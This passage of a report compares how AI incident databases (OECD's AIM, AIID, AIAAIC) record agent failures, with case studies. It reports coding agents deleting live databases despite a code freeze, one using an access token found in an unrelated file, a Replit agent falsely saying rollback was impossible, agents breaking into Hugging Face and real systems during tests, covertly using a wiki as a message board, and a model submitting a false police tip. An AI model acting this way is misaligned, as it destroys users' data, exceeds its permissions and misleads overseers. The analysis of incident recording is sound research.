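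Four more records had appeared by 6 September, bringing the total to at least 12. The four-day window can explain why most of them are separate, but not the split on 21 July, only a day after AIM's first record. The similarity check should have joined those two records. Both summaries describe an autonomous agent's break-in at Hugging Face, so the search probably found the earlier record and o3-mini classified the new one as a different event. If so, a longer window alone wouldn't prevent such splits.

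A search of AIM for incidents involving OpenAI could miss the original record, which doesn't identify who was responsible. The delay in detection is described in the text of the 25 July record, but no field makes it searchable. Treating each record as a separate incident would count this break-in a dozen times.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record of the break-in, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The incident date is 11 July, and an editor's note gives separate dates for the intrusion, Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's admission and a technical reconstruction that researchers published on 25 September. The reports include that reconstruction and the two companies' accounts. AIM looks for incidents only in the news, so it gets such documents second-hand. But the AIID's record is this good because an editor was still updating it more than two months later, and no small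 team could do that for 30 new records a day.

Some of AIM's decisions to record related attacks separately are defensible. OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a German programming site, and used it as a covert message board. That attack had a different victim, and on 4 September AIM gave it a separate record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026). Two days later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the same takeover with the Hugging Face attack.

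AIM also combines events that should have separate records. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) uses one set of fields to describe escapes by models from four companies, and its *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) does the same for three companies. A record dated 1 December combines a real attack on Canadian government networks with a British test in which GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The Canadian attack justifies the label "incident", but AIM bases its published reason on the test, which it treats as realised harm.

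A record can contradict itself. In the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), dated 27 August, the summary describes an OpenAI model disrupting Hugging Face's operations, but the explanation states that no harm has occurred and labels the event a hazard. Such mismatches are likely because one model chooses the label and another writes the summary, possibly from different texts. Here the explanation seems to be about an article on a new feature that lets OpenAI's coding agent run for days without supervision.

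### Leaked agent code as a hazard

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the leak covered around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The OECD's late-April record, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities*, focuses on what the code revealed about Conway, a platform for agents that run in the background across a user's devices. AIM labelled it a hazard because such agents could lead to security breaches or a loss of user control.

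That is a reasonable use of the category, but the way AIM reached the label is less reassuring. The record lists four articles, all in Chinese, and only one is mainly about the leak. AIM labelled that article a hazard, along with one about why AI companies hold back their strongest models. The other two cover complaints that Claude had become worse at its work, and AIM classified both as Complementary Information. The four articles therefore split evenly between the two labels, and the methodology has no rule for ties or for articles in a category it doesn't mention. The explanation at the top of the record is copied from the one for the article on holding back models and doesn't mention the leak.

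AIM had already recorded the leak at least four times:

- The OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), dated 30 March, is an incident. The explanation counts the exposure of proprietary code as a violation of intellectual property rights, although the summary says there was no direct harm.
- The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), dated 31 March, is a hazard. It combines the leak with an unrelated dispute, and the explanation is about a third matter, Claude's military use.
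- The OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026), dated 3 April, is an incident. Criminals disguised malware as the leaked code and stole developers' credentials.
- The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), dated 7 April, is a hazard. Here the explanation concerns a powerful new model that Anthropic had decided not to release widely.

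The malware is a clear example of a hazard turning into an incident, but AIM put it in a separate record and went back to labelling the leak a hazard. A single record with a date for each stage would be more useful to analysts, because it would show how long people had to prevent the harm.

The hazard category is also very broad in practice. Eight of the 20 newest records on 2 December were hazards, including a warning that advanced AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. None of the eight was a near miss, in which an AI system almost caused harm. Because the OECD also classifies near misses as hazards, an agent that almost wiped a database would have the same label as these forecasts and announcements. A field that separated near misses from predictions would make the category much more useful for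 studying agents.

### Daily, worldwide and under one definition

AIM's speed and reach are still advantages. It had a record of the Hugging Face break-in four days after the company disclosed it. The 20 newest records on 12 November covered 12 countries, including Serbia, Bulgaria and Norway. AIM can also process articles in languages that a small team of editors may not read. This breadth makes it useful for tracking press coverage of AI around the world. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data this way, sorting the reports into 14 themes.

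AIM applies one definition everywhere, which should make its records comparable, and it publishes a reason for each label, so outsiders can see where a label went wrong. But it recorded one leak as two incidents and three hazards, mainly because it applies the definition to bundles of articles that change as the coverage moves on. For incidents involving agents, AIM is therefore best used as an alert service. Researchers can learn from it that something has happened, but they still have to combine the duplicates and read the sources before counting incidents or comparing their causes.

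Even with better matching, the monitor would miss events that never reach the press. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that the media and academic publications probably cover only a small subset of incidents. Letting people submit incidents directly could help, and the OECD plans an open submission process that would follow its common reporting framework. On 2 December 2026, however, its methodology page still described the process as "currently being developed", as it had in September 2025.

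The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These could supply the findings about causes and responsibility that early news stories lack, but they usually come months or years after the event. To use them well, the OECD would need a way to attach them to existing records and rewrite the summaries.

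## The AIAAIC repository: incidents and controversies entered by hand

People choose and write AIAAIC's entries, and they add far fewer than the OECD's monitor, AIM. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, reports that in September 2024 the repository held 622 entries on events from 2023 and 2024. That is about 30 a month, roughly what AIM now adds in a day.

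Charlie Pownall founded the repository and runs it from the United Kingdom as managing editor, with help from contributors. In *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) describe it as privately funded and non-profit. They interviewed Pownall for their review of four incident databases and report that AIAAIC aims to supply impartial data and let readers draw their own conclusions.

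Entries go through six steps: detection, assessment, classification, summarisation, approval by Pownall and publication. The editors find cases through Google Alerts, news feeds, newsletters and public submissions. If it isn't clear that a case qualifies, they put it on a "pending" page until they have assessed it.

In 2023, AIAAIC accepted a case only if trusted mainstream outlets, such as Reuters or the Financial Times, had covered it. Coverage in technical media alone was not enough. This rule kept out rumours, but it probably kept out some agent failures too. For example, a programmer whose coding agent deleted a project might describe it in a forum post that only a technical site picked up. The AIID could accept that case based on one good source. By November 2025, AIAAIC's submission form invited links to research, investigations and audits as well as news, so it may have relaxed the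 rule.

The form requires the submitter's real name and email address, although AIAAIC promises to keep reports confidential. The AIID accepts anonymous submissions, so an employee reporting their own company's agent may prefer it.

### Incidents, issues, systems and data

Although AIAAIC has "controversies" in its name, it has no entry type for them. Rodrigues and colleagues list four types:

- **Incident:** a sudden event that becomes public and causes or threatens disruption.
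- **Issue:** a concern that people have raised publicly about a system, without evidence of a public incident or recognised harm.
- **System:** a technology programme, project or product, and its governance.
- **Data:** a dataset that someone has shown to be inaccurate, biased, overly intrusive or otherwise faulty, or that contributes to issues or incidents.

AIAAIC would class most controversies without a triggering event as issues. It uses "issue" more broadly than the AIID does, to include objections to the nature of a system as well as to the harm it might do. If staff complained publicly that their employer was using an agent to monitor them, AIAAIC could record an issue even if the agent worked as intended.

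Anyone counting incidents therefore has to filter the entries by type first. The repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). But some entries labelled as incidents are still doubtful. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre as incidents, although no AI application produced either. These entries make sense in a repository that began as a study of reputational risk, but a researcher who wants to know how often AI systems fail has to exclude them.

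The mixture of types could help researchers measure how long public concern about an agent came before harm. If AIAAIC has an issue entry about an agent and later adds an incident involving the same product, a researcher can compare the two dates.

### The fields, applied to an agent

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* reproduces AIAAIC's field definitions as they stood in autumn 2024. The right-hand column below shows how an editor might fill in the fields for the invented case of the wholesaler's agent, which entered wrong discounts for six weeks.

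| Field | What it holds | Possible entry for the wholesaler's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | System, incident, issue or data | Incident |
| Released | The year the system launched (also the month on the website) | The agent's launch date |
| Occurred | The year the event happened or first happened (also the month on the website) | March |
| Country | Where the event originated or mainly took place | The wholesaler's country |
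| Sector | The industry the system mainly targets | Wholesale trade |
| Deployer | Whoever runs the system day to day, or the platform that hosts it | The wholesaler |
| Developer | Whoever designed, supplied or commissioned the system, or adapted a general-purpose system for a specific use | The agent's vendor, and perhaps the wholesaler |
| System name | The system or dataset involved | The agent's product name |
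| Technology | The type of technology | AI agent |
| Purpose | The system's aim | Maintaining supplier records |
| Media trigger | The internal or external trigger for the public incident or issue | The supplier's complaint, or the magazine's article |
| Issue | Concerns about the system, its governance or third parties | Accuracy |
| Harm | Actual negative effects, direct or indirect | Financial loss |

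Each entry also has an ID, a headline and links to sources, and Agarwal and Nene list a separate field for transparency. The "issue" field, which is different from the "issue" entry type, was still called "risks" in 2023 and had labels such as accuracy, bias, governance, privacy, safety and transparency.

None of these fields is meant for recording autonomy. An editor could mention an agent under "technology", but such a mention has the same limits as the AIID's agent tag. *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore marks AIAAIC's coverage of how an agent failed as "not explicit".

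The repository defines "developer" unusually broadly, which is partly an advantage. A company that builds an accounting agent on another company's model counts as a developer because it adapted a general-purpose system. If the wholesaler configured the agent itself, it could be both developer and deployer. However, the entry wouldn't show which company decided to let the agent edit accounts without approval.

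AIAAIC has no field for the date of discovery, so an analyst cannot calculate the **time to detection**. Adding one would help only if AIAAIC also made its dates more precise. Its spreadsheet gives only the year, so the date the wrong discounts began and the date the bookkeeper found them would be the same. If it also gave the months, March and April, the delay could be anything from one to 60 days. The actual delay was 42 days.

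"Media trigger" is the closest field to a cause, but it covers what made the event public. If a wholesaler's AI agent misread invoices, for example, the field might show that a supplier's complaint led a magazine to report it, but not why the agent made the mistake. In November 2025, AIAAIC's submission form also had no questions about causes, autonomy or discovery.

AIAAIC has put more work into harms. Pownall, Prajapati and colleagues propose a taxonomy of them in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), arguing that existing taxonomies are often narrow or unclear and tend to serve practitioners and governments better than the wider public. The repository's own scheme, as Agarwal and Nene list it, divides harms into external ones, which affect individuals, society or the environment, and internal ones, which are reputational, operational,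 financial or legal. The loss to the wholesaler's suppliers doesn't fit neatly, because it is financial but falls on outside businesses.

Readers also need a "premium" membership to see the harm data. It is free, but members have to provide some information about themselves. Anyone can download the AIID's full database without this step.

### Eighteen columns out of 26

Agarwal and Nene, who work at an Indian government telecommunications centre and a defence institute, wanted AIAAIC and the AIID to use a common set of fields. They listed the fields the two databases already had, added those they thought were missing, and arrived at 26 public fields plus four hidden ones about the submitter. AIAAIC had 18 of the 26 and the AIID had 7.

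Neither database had fields for the cause of an incident, its severity or the version of the AI application. A version field would help editors judge whether two agent failures involved the same system.

The comparison understates what both databases record. Agarwal and Nene mark the AIID as lacking links to news articles, although every AIID record has at least one report attached, and they leave out its optional taxonomies. They mark AIAAIC as having no incident summary, although its editors summarise every case before publication. They seem to have compared only the databases' main columns, and their point about causes still holds for those columns.

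Their proposed schema would fill only part of the gap for agents, because it has a field for root causes and contributing factors but none for autonomy or the date of discovery. They also propose a taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure, with four categories of cause: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. The wholesaler's case could fall under the first, which includes "faulty automation", or the last, which includes "oversight errors", so an editor who had to pick one would leave out part of the explanation.

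### Finding causes in 202 entries

The Waterloo researchers worked out the causes from the text of AIAAIC's entries. From the 622 entries on events in 2023 and 2024, they selected 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They removed duplicates, added new entries until 1 November 2024 and screened out entries that described a system without any verified harm, risk or public concern. This left 202 incidents.

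Two researchers read the entries line by line and independently labelled each one with the type of incident, its causes, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed. They met every week to settle disagreements and refine the categories. An incident could have several labels of each kind, so the figures for each question can add up to more than 202:

| Question | Most common answers | No information |
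|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Lack of informed consent or transparency (81), abuse of AI tools (54), legal non-compliance (32) | 15 |
| Who was responsible? | AI developers and their partners (67), malicious people (51), organisations using AI (38) | 18 |
| Who disclosed it? | Victims and the general public (76), media (49), law enforcement and legal authorities (46) | 14 |
| What followed? | Public backlash or concern (91), harm to an individual (56), harm to groups or the public (44) | 18 |

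The researchers traced 117 incidents (58%) at least partly to organisations' policies and decisions, and only 25 (12%) to technical faults such as malfunctions and bias. They concluded that poor organisational decisions and legal non-compliance cause many AI incidents.

I'd be cautious about that ratio.

The most common cause, "lack of informed consent," partly restates the incident it is meant to explain. When a company trains a model on its users' posts without asking them, the phrase describes the wrong more than the reason for it. A few causes also reflect AIAAIC's interest in controversies. The researchers attributed six incidents to the public's lack of trust in AI. In one of them, the recorded incident was opposition by more than 56,000 parents that delayed South Korea's plan for AI textbooks.

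The selection also affects the percentages. The researchers checked 20 random entries that AIAAIC had not labelled as privacy or ethical issues, and 12 of them met the study's definitions. At that rate, about 250 of the 412 unlabelled entries would have qualified, which is more than the study analysed. The researchers saw the same patterns in the sample and decided they had enough data. This reasonably supports their list of categories, but it doesn't show that the categories would be equally common in the entries they left out.

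For classifying agent incidents, the study's codebook is more useful than its totals. A researcher could label the wholesaler's case with both "AI malfunction" and "lack of AI fail-safe measures", and hold both the algorithm and the wholesaler responsible. The MIT taxonomy's "entity" field would allow only one responsible party. But the codebook's labels have no order, so they wouldn't show that the firm removed human approval before the agent misread the invoices. The study also has few precedents for this kind of failure. Only four of its incidents involved a lack of fail-safe measures, and five involved too much trust in AI. The sample would probably have excluded an incident in which an agent deleted a company's database, unless AIAAIC had labelled it as a privacy or ethical issue.

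AI developers disclosed six of the 202 incidents and organisations using AI disclosed four, though these parties are the most likely to hold an agent's logs. AIAAIC's reliance on press coverage may understate their share, since a company's own report doesn't qualify until a suitable outlet covers it.

The disclosure labels also record who told the public about a problem, which may not be who first noticed it. In the wholesaler's case, a supplier alerted the firm on 14 April and a trade magazine reported the problem publicly in May. The study's label would depend on which of them counted as the source, and neither label would show that the agent had been making errors since 3 March.

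## Two deleted databases, Replit and PocketOS, as the records describe them

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building. In April 2026, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The people who lost the data published detailed accounts, which outsiders can compare with the incident databases' records.

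### What happened

SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building the app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze" to protect the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent received 11 warnings in capital letters but kept making changes. Nine days into the project, after some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records on executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

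The agent could reach this data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and real customers, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from those used by real customers.

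PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on Friday 24 April in the company's staging environment, which is for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send one command to Railway's application programming interface (API), through which programs control the service. The command deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

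PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes, and Railway's API required no confirmation. Deleting the volume also deleted the backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some for a single project, but admits that the easiest route produced one with too much access. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data. It also made API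 deletions reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard, according to *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

The OECD's record mentions a "30-hour outage". In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting to learn whether Railway could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps, so the outage was probably shorter.

### The records side by side

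The AIID records the Replit deletion as *Incident 1152* and the PocketOS deletion as *Incident 1469*. The OECD's AIM also covers both, the first under the title *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes its own record of the Replit case, AIR-2025-0061. The table shows whether each record gives a fact in a field, only in prose or not at all.

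| Fact | AIID, Replit | AIID, PocketOS | AIM, Replit | AIM, PocketOS | Agent registry, Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Field: 18 July 2025 | Field: 24 April 2026 | Field | Field: 27 April 2026 | Field, for the disclosure |
| Harm | Prose: data loss, loss of trust | Prose: data loss, disruption | Field: economic/property, reputational | Field: economic/property, reputational | Field: realised harm |
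| Parties | Field | Field | Names in prose, type of victim in a field | Names in prose, types of victim in a field | Field |
| Main cause | Field: AI | Field: AI | Prose: malfunction and misuse | Prose: the agent's decision | Fields for trigger and causal role |
| Contributing causes | Absent | Prose: broad token | Absent | Absent | Field for safeguards |
| Autonomy | Agent tag only | Agent tag only | Absent | Prose: "autonomous decision" | Field: semi-autonomous |
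| Time to detection | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Web searches turned up no entry for either event in the AIAAIC repository, although entries may exist. Fortune's article would have qualified the Replit case under the repository's 2023 rule on mainstream coverage. The PocketOS case might not have qualified, because all three reports attached to its AIID record come from technology and gaming sites.

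The two AIID records have the same MIT labels. The main cause is "AI", the outcome is unintentional, the timing is post-deployment and the subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness". These labels don't show that one agent broke an explicit freeze and gave false information about recovery, while the other used a token meant for something else.

The AIID's links between records don't connect the two cases either. For PocketOS, the automatic list of similar incidents includes an unbalanced video game, a security robot that ended up in a fountain and the 2016 hack of a cryptocurrency fund called the DAO. The editors linked the Replit case to one in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files, but they didn't link PocketOS to either. A reader looking for all three would do better to search for the tag "AI agent systems", which at least the Replit and PocketOS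 records share.

AIM's harm labels are also the same for both events. For PocketOS, AIM sensibly adds consumers to the affected stakeholders, since people couldn't collect their cars. Other labels are less reliable. AIM includes "Real estate" among the industries for PocketOS, perhaps because its summary describes the company's product as a "rental management platform" without mentioning cars. It labels the Replit agent's task "Interaction support/chatbots" and the Cursor agent's "Goal-driven organisation", although both agents were writing code and running commands. Anyone searching by either label would find only one of the deletions.

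### Whose agent was it?

Lemkin and Crane were both using another company's coding agent on their own projects, but the AIID assigns them different roles. It lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS also as a harmed party. In the Replit record, it lists SaaStr and Lemkin only as harmed parties, and Replit as both developer and deployer.

The editors' guide allows either choice. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system. Replit operated the agent on its own platform, and Lemkin selected and used it, so both qualify. The record would be more complete if it listed both. Listing PocketOS twice isn't contradictory either, because "deployer" describes a role and doesn't assign blame.

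Several other records, like the PocketOS one, list the user as both deployer and harmed party. On the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, these users include the man whose drive Google's Antigravity wiped, in a record that lists Google as both developer and deployer. They also include Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, after an agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite her commands to stop. An analyst could search for parties listed in both roles to see how often agents harm the people using them. That search would find PocketOS, the Antigravity user and Yue, but not Lemkin.

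The record lists Railway's API and volumes among the implicated systems but doesn't name the company in any of the entity fields. Railway didn't develop or deploy the agent, so no field obviously fits it, even though its API carried out the deletion and it later changed the product to prevent a repeat. Agents often act through third-party services, so this gap will affect many other records.

### An "autonomous decision" with no autonomy label

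AIM's explanation for the PocketOS record attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database, but neither that record nor the Replit one has an autonomy level. Anyone filtering AIM by autonomy level would therefore miss both events.

The phrase wouldn't be enough to choose a level anyway. It suggests that nobody asked for the deletion, and Crane confirms this. That rules out two of the four levels on the OECD's scale, the one where the system only supports a human and the one where a human "in the loop" approves each action. To choose between "on the loop" and "out of the loop", an editor would need to know whether anyone was watching and could step in. Crane doesn't mention anyone watching the agent, and even an attentive person would have struggled to stop a nine-second deletion. It would make sense to count a person as "on the loop" only if they have a realistic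 chance to intervene.

Only *The Agent Incident Registry* gives an autonomy label in these five records. It classifies the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because the agent ran several consequential commands without getting approval for each one, but did so within a coding task a user had given it.

### The agent's step and the conditions around it

Crane doesn't put all the blame on the model. He calls the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". The main steps, in order, were these:

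| Step | Who was responsible | AIID record | AIM record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's easiest route produces a token with access to the whole account | Railway | Prose, but only that the token was broad | Absent |
| PocketOS stores the token where the agent can read it | PocketOS | Absent | Absent |
| The agent deletes a volume without checking what it holds | The agent, with Cursor and Anthropic as developers | Prose | Prose |
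| The API carries out the deletion at once, without confirmation | Railway | Implied by a mention of patched safeguards | Absent |
| The backups become unavailable too | Railway | Prose, as part of the loss | Prose, as part of the loss |

The AIID's description is better than AIM's because it mentions the token's broad permissions. Neither record mentions that the API needed no confirmation. Both say the agent destroyed PocketOS's backups, but not that the command that deleted the volume could delete them too. AIM's summary also attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane's account describes a more specific mistake, in which the agent wrongly assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment.

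For Replit, both incident databases leave out the shared database, which SaaStr calls the biggest issue. This omission makes the case look mostly like one of an agent ignoring instructions. It also obscures a practical lesson for companies that will never use Replit, which is that they can keep their agents away from live data.

AIM's text can include such causes. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club along with its backups. The summary attributes this to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", and the explanation mentions the lack of manual review and backup checks. The event is very similar to the PocketOS deletion, so the difference between the records probably comes from what the news articles emphasised. As long as AIM has no field for safeguards, whether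 a record mentions them will depend on that emphasis.

As Abdelwahab argues, the API treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from any authorised script, but an ordinary deployment script wouldn't have searched through unrelated files for a token. Railway's fix shows that the outcome also depended heavily on the platform. If the 48-hour delay had already applied to API deletions, PocketOS could have undone the agent's mistake. The damage would have been far smaller, and the event might never have been recorded in an incident database.

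Both men also have reasons to stress the other side's role. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his post, and Abdelwahab was writing on the blog of the company that Crane was criticising. An editor can't settle the disagreement, but could list the causes and note who asserted each one. The single label "AI" in the MIT "entity" field doesn't record the disagreement.

The agents' explanations deserve even more caution. After the deletion, the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is useful evidence of the agent's instructions but weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The Replit agent's equally confident statement about rollback was wrong.

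### Minutes to notice, longer to learn the data was safe

In the PocketOS case, the time to detection was at most 10 minutes, because Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive by then. None of the records includes this. The "nine seconds" in the title of AIM's record is how long the deletion took, and someone extracting times automatically could easily mistake it for the delay before discovery.

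The Replit delay is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day, and SaaStr reports that it happened after nine days of work, so he probably noticed within hours. The AIID dates the incident 18 July, the day Lemkin announced the loss in a post on X that The Stack reproduces. That date could be that of the deletion, the discovery or the announcement, though the difference hardly matters with a delay this short.

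Both owners took longer to learn that their data was recoverable. Lemkin believed the agent's claim about rollback, although Replit's introductory documentation described the feature, as The Stack pointed out. Crane waited more than 30 hours without an answer and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This second delay caused much of the harm in the PocketOS case, and no incident database has a field for it.

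AIM's records also preserve the early, mistaken belief that the data was permanently lost. The explanation for Replit refers to "permanent data loss", and the PocketOS record describes significant data loss without mentioning the recovery, which Tom's Hardware later reported. The AIID's PocketOS description mentions that Railway helped recover the data. Its Replit description implies a recovery by noting that the agent's false claim delayed it. A field for whether and when the harm was reversed would let researchers distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones.

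### Unusually easy cases

These events suit an incident database much better than the wholesaler's six weeks of wrong discounts. The harm was sudden, so a single date is nearly enough to record when it happened. Each owner noticed almost immediately and knew which agent was responsible, because he had been working with it. It was also clear where each deletion began and ended, so an editor didn't need to decide how many incidents had occurred.

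The evidence was also unusually good. Both founders published what the agent had done, and both vendors responded publicly within days. Crane also published the command that deleted the volume and invited reporters to contact him. The AIID's editors created a record for PocketOS within a week. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists PocketOS as incident 1469, and the incidents added by the end of April run up to 1470.

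Public posts about the PocketOS deletion covered how quickly Crane noticed it, what access the token gave and whether Railway's API required confirmation. Editors could have recorded these facts if the databases had fields for them, so the databases' design explains the gaps in this case better than a lack of evidence does.

The two cases are a poor guide to agent incidents in general. Both involve coding agents, destructive commands and founders willing to describe an embarrassing failure to a large audience. Even among deletions, the public cases are probably skewed toward those in which recovery was slow or seemed impossible, because a company that restores its database from a good backup within an hour has little reason to write about it. Anyone who estimated the typical time to detection from Replit and PocketOS would get minutes or hours. That estimate may be right for agents that delete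 a database while their user is at the keyboard, but it is almost no use for agents whose mistakes look like ordinary work.

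## The false police tip in Philadelphia and other incidents found late

The Philadelphia Police Department has a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was false, which the police found out 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

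SaaStr and PocketOS were almost certain to notice that their data was gone, but the false tip in Philadelphia was harder to notice because it only added one more submission to a web form.

### Eighty-one days

Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was on the police site. After hearing from Anthropic, the police searched the site's tip records and found the submission. It was labeled as spam, and the site had never forwarded it to them.

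Anthropic also told the police that it would publish a report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October. One of its four categories of behaviour is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly because they asked Anthropic not to, so the public knows about Philadelphia only because the police made their own statement. Fortune mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped beforehand. An incident database could list the victim in that case only as a government agency, and its editors would have nobody to ask about the delay.

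Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. The police took the tip more seriously. In a statement, they referred to "real victims, grieving families", and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic hadn't informed them for months. The tip did little damage, but only because the website treated it as spam, not because Anthropic's safeguards caught it. If it had got through, a detective could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone corrected it.

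The police found out after 81 days, but Fortune's account doesn't give the date Anthropic found out. By 9 September, Anthropic had searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of unauthorised access to real systems, and reported nothing as severe as four break-ins it already knew about. If that search covered the Philadelphia run, Anthropic's staff may have seen the tip by then and considered it minor. They may instead have found it only in October.

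If Anthropic learned of the tip in October, its monitoring was slow, but if it learned in August, the monitoring worked reasonably well and the company was slow to tell the police. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, and a single field for time to detection wouldn't show it. A record would need separate dates for when the operator and the affected party found out.

The spam label also makes it harder to date the detection. If a person at the website applied it in July, they dealt with the tip almost at once without realising that an AI agent had written it. A database would need a rule for such cases. Because nobody can stop an agent they don't know about, the sensible rule is to count detection from when somebody learns that an agent was responsible.

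### What incident 1751 holds

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the case as incident 1751, "Anthropic AI Agent Reportedly Submitted a Fabricated Homicide Tip to Police in Philadelphia", with five reports. The database's page for agent systems tags Claude Haiku 4.5 among the implicated systems and the Philadelphia Police Department, police departments, law enforcement and "epistemic integrity" among the harmed parties.

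Those last tags don't show whether the police were harmed or only nearly harmed. The tip looks more like a near harm, because spam handling outside Anthropic's system kept it from reaching an investigator. The OECD would probably class it as a hazard, unless someone counts the false entry in police records as a harm.

The timeline has at least four dates, and the record has room for one:

| Event | Date | Where a reader could find it |
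|---|---|---|
| The agent submits the tip | 18 July 2026 | The incident date, if the editors follow their usual rule |
| Anthropic finds out | Not public | Nowhere |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October 2026 | Prose or the attached news reports |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October 2026 | Publication dates of the attached reports |

Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the incident date should be 18 July, because the sources establish when the agent acted. The earliest report appeared about 83 days later, although the dates don't show who knew what during that time. If an editor used the publication date instead, the entry would not show this delay.

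The record also lacks detail on autonomy, since it has only the agent tag. A person at Anthropic gave the model its general job, but the model made up the specific task, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone approved the submission. That would be "out of the loop" on the OECD's scale and Autonomy1 in CSETv1.

A web search found no AIM record of the tip, but it returned no AIM pages newer than June 2026, so a record may well exist. It would probably be dated 9 or 10 October, when the news broke. Because of AIM's four-day window, anything journalists learned later about Anthropic's delay could end up in a different record. The AIAAIC repository could also include the case, but its spreadsheet would date the tip, its discovery and its disclosure only as "2026".

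### Three break-ins dated to their announcement

The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page dates incidents 1627, 1628 and 1629 to 30 July 2026, which isn't when the actions took place. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems, but it got into a real organisation's systems instead.

That is the day Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out. The report gives a fuller sequence:

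- **April:** The earliest of the incidents took place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Anthropic started checking its own test transcripts because of that disclosure, found signs of a problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- **24 July:** It had identified all three incidents, after a review that covered 141,006 test runs.
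- **27 July:** It notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and the affected organisations. It was still trying to reach one of the three when it published.

Anthropic gives no day for the April incidents, so the true delays can only be ranges. The table compares them with the figures an analyst would get by treating 30 July as the date of the action:

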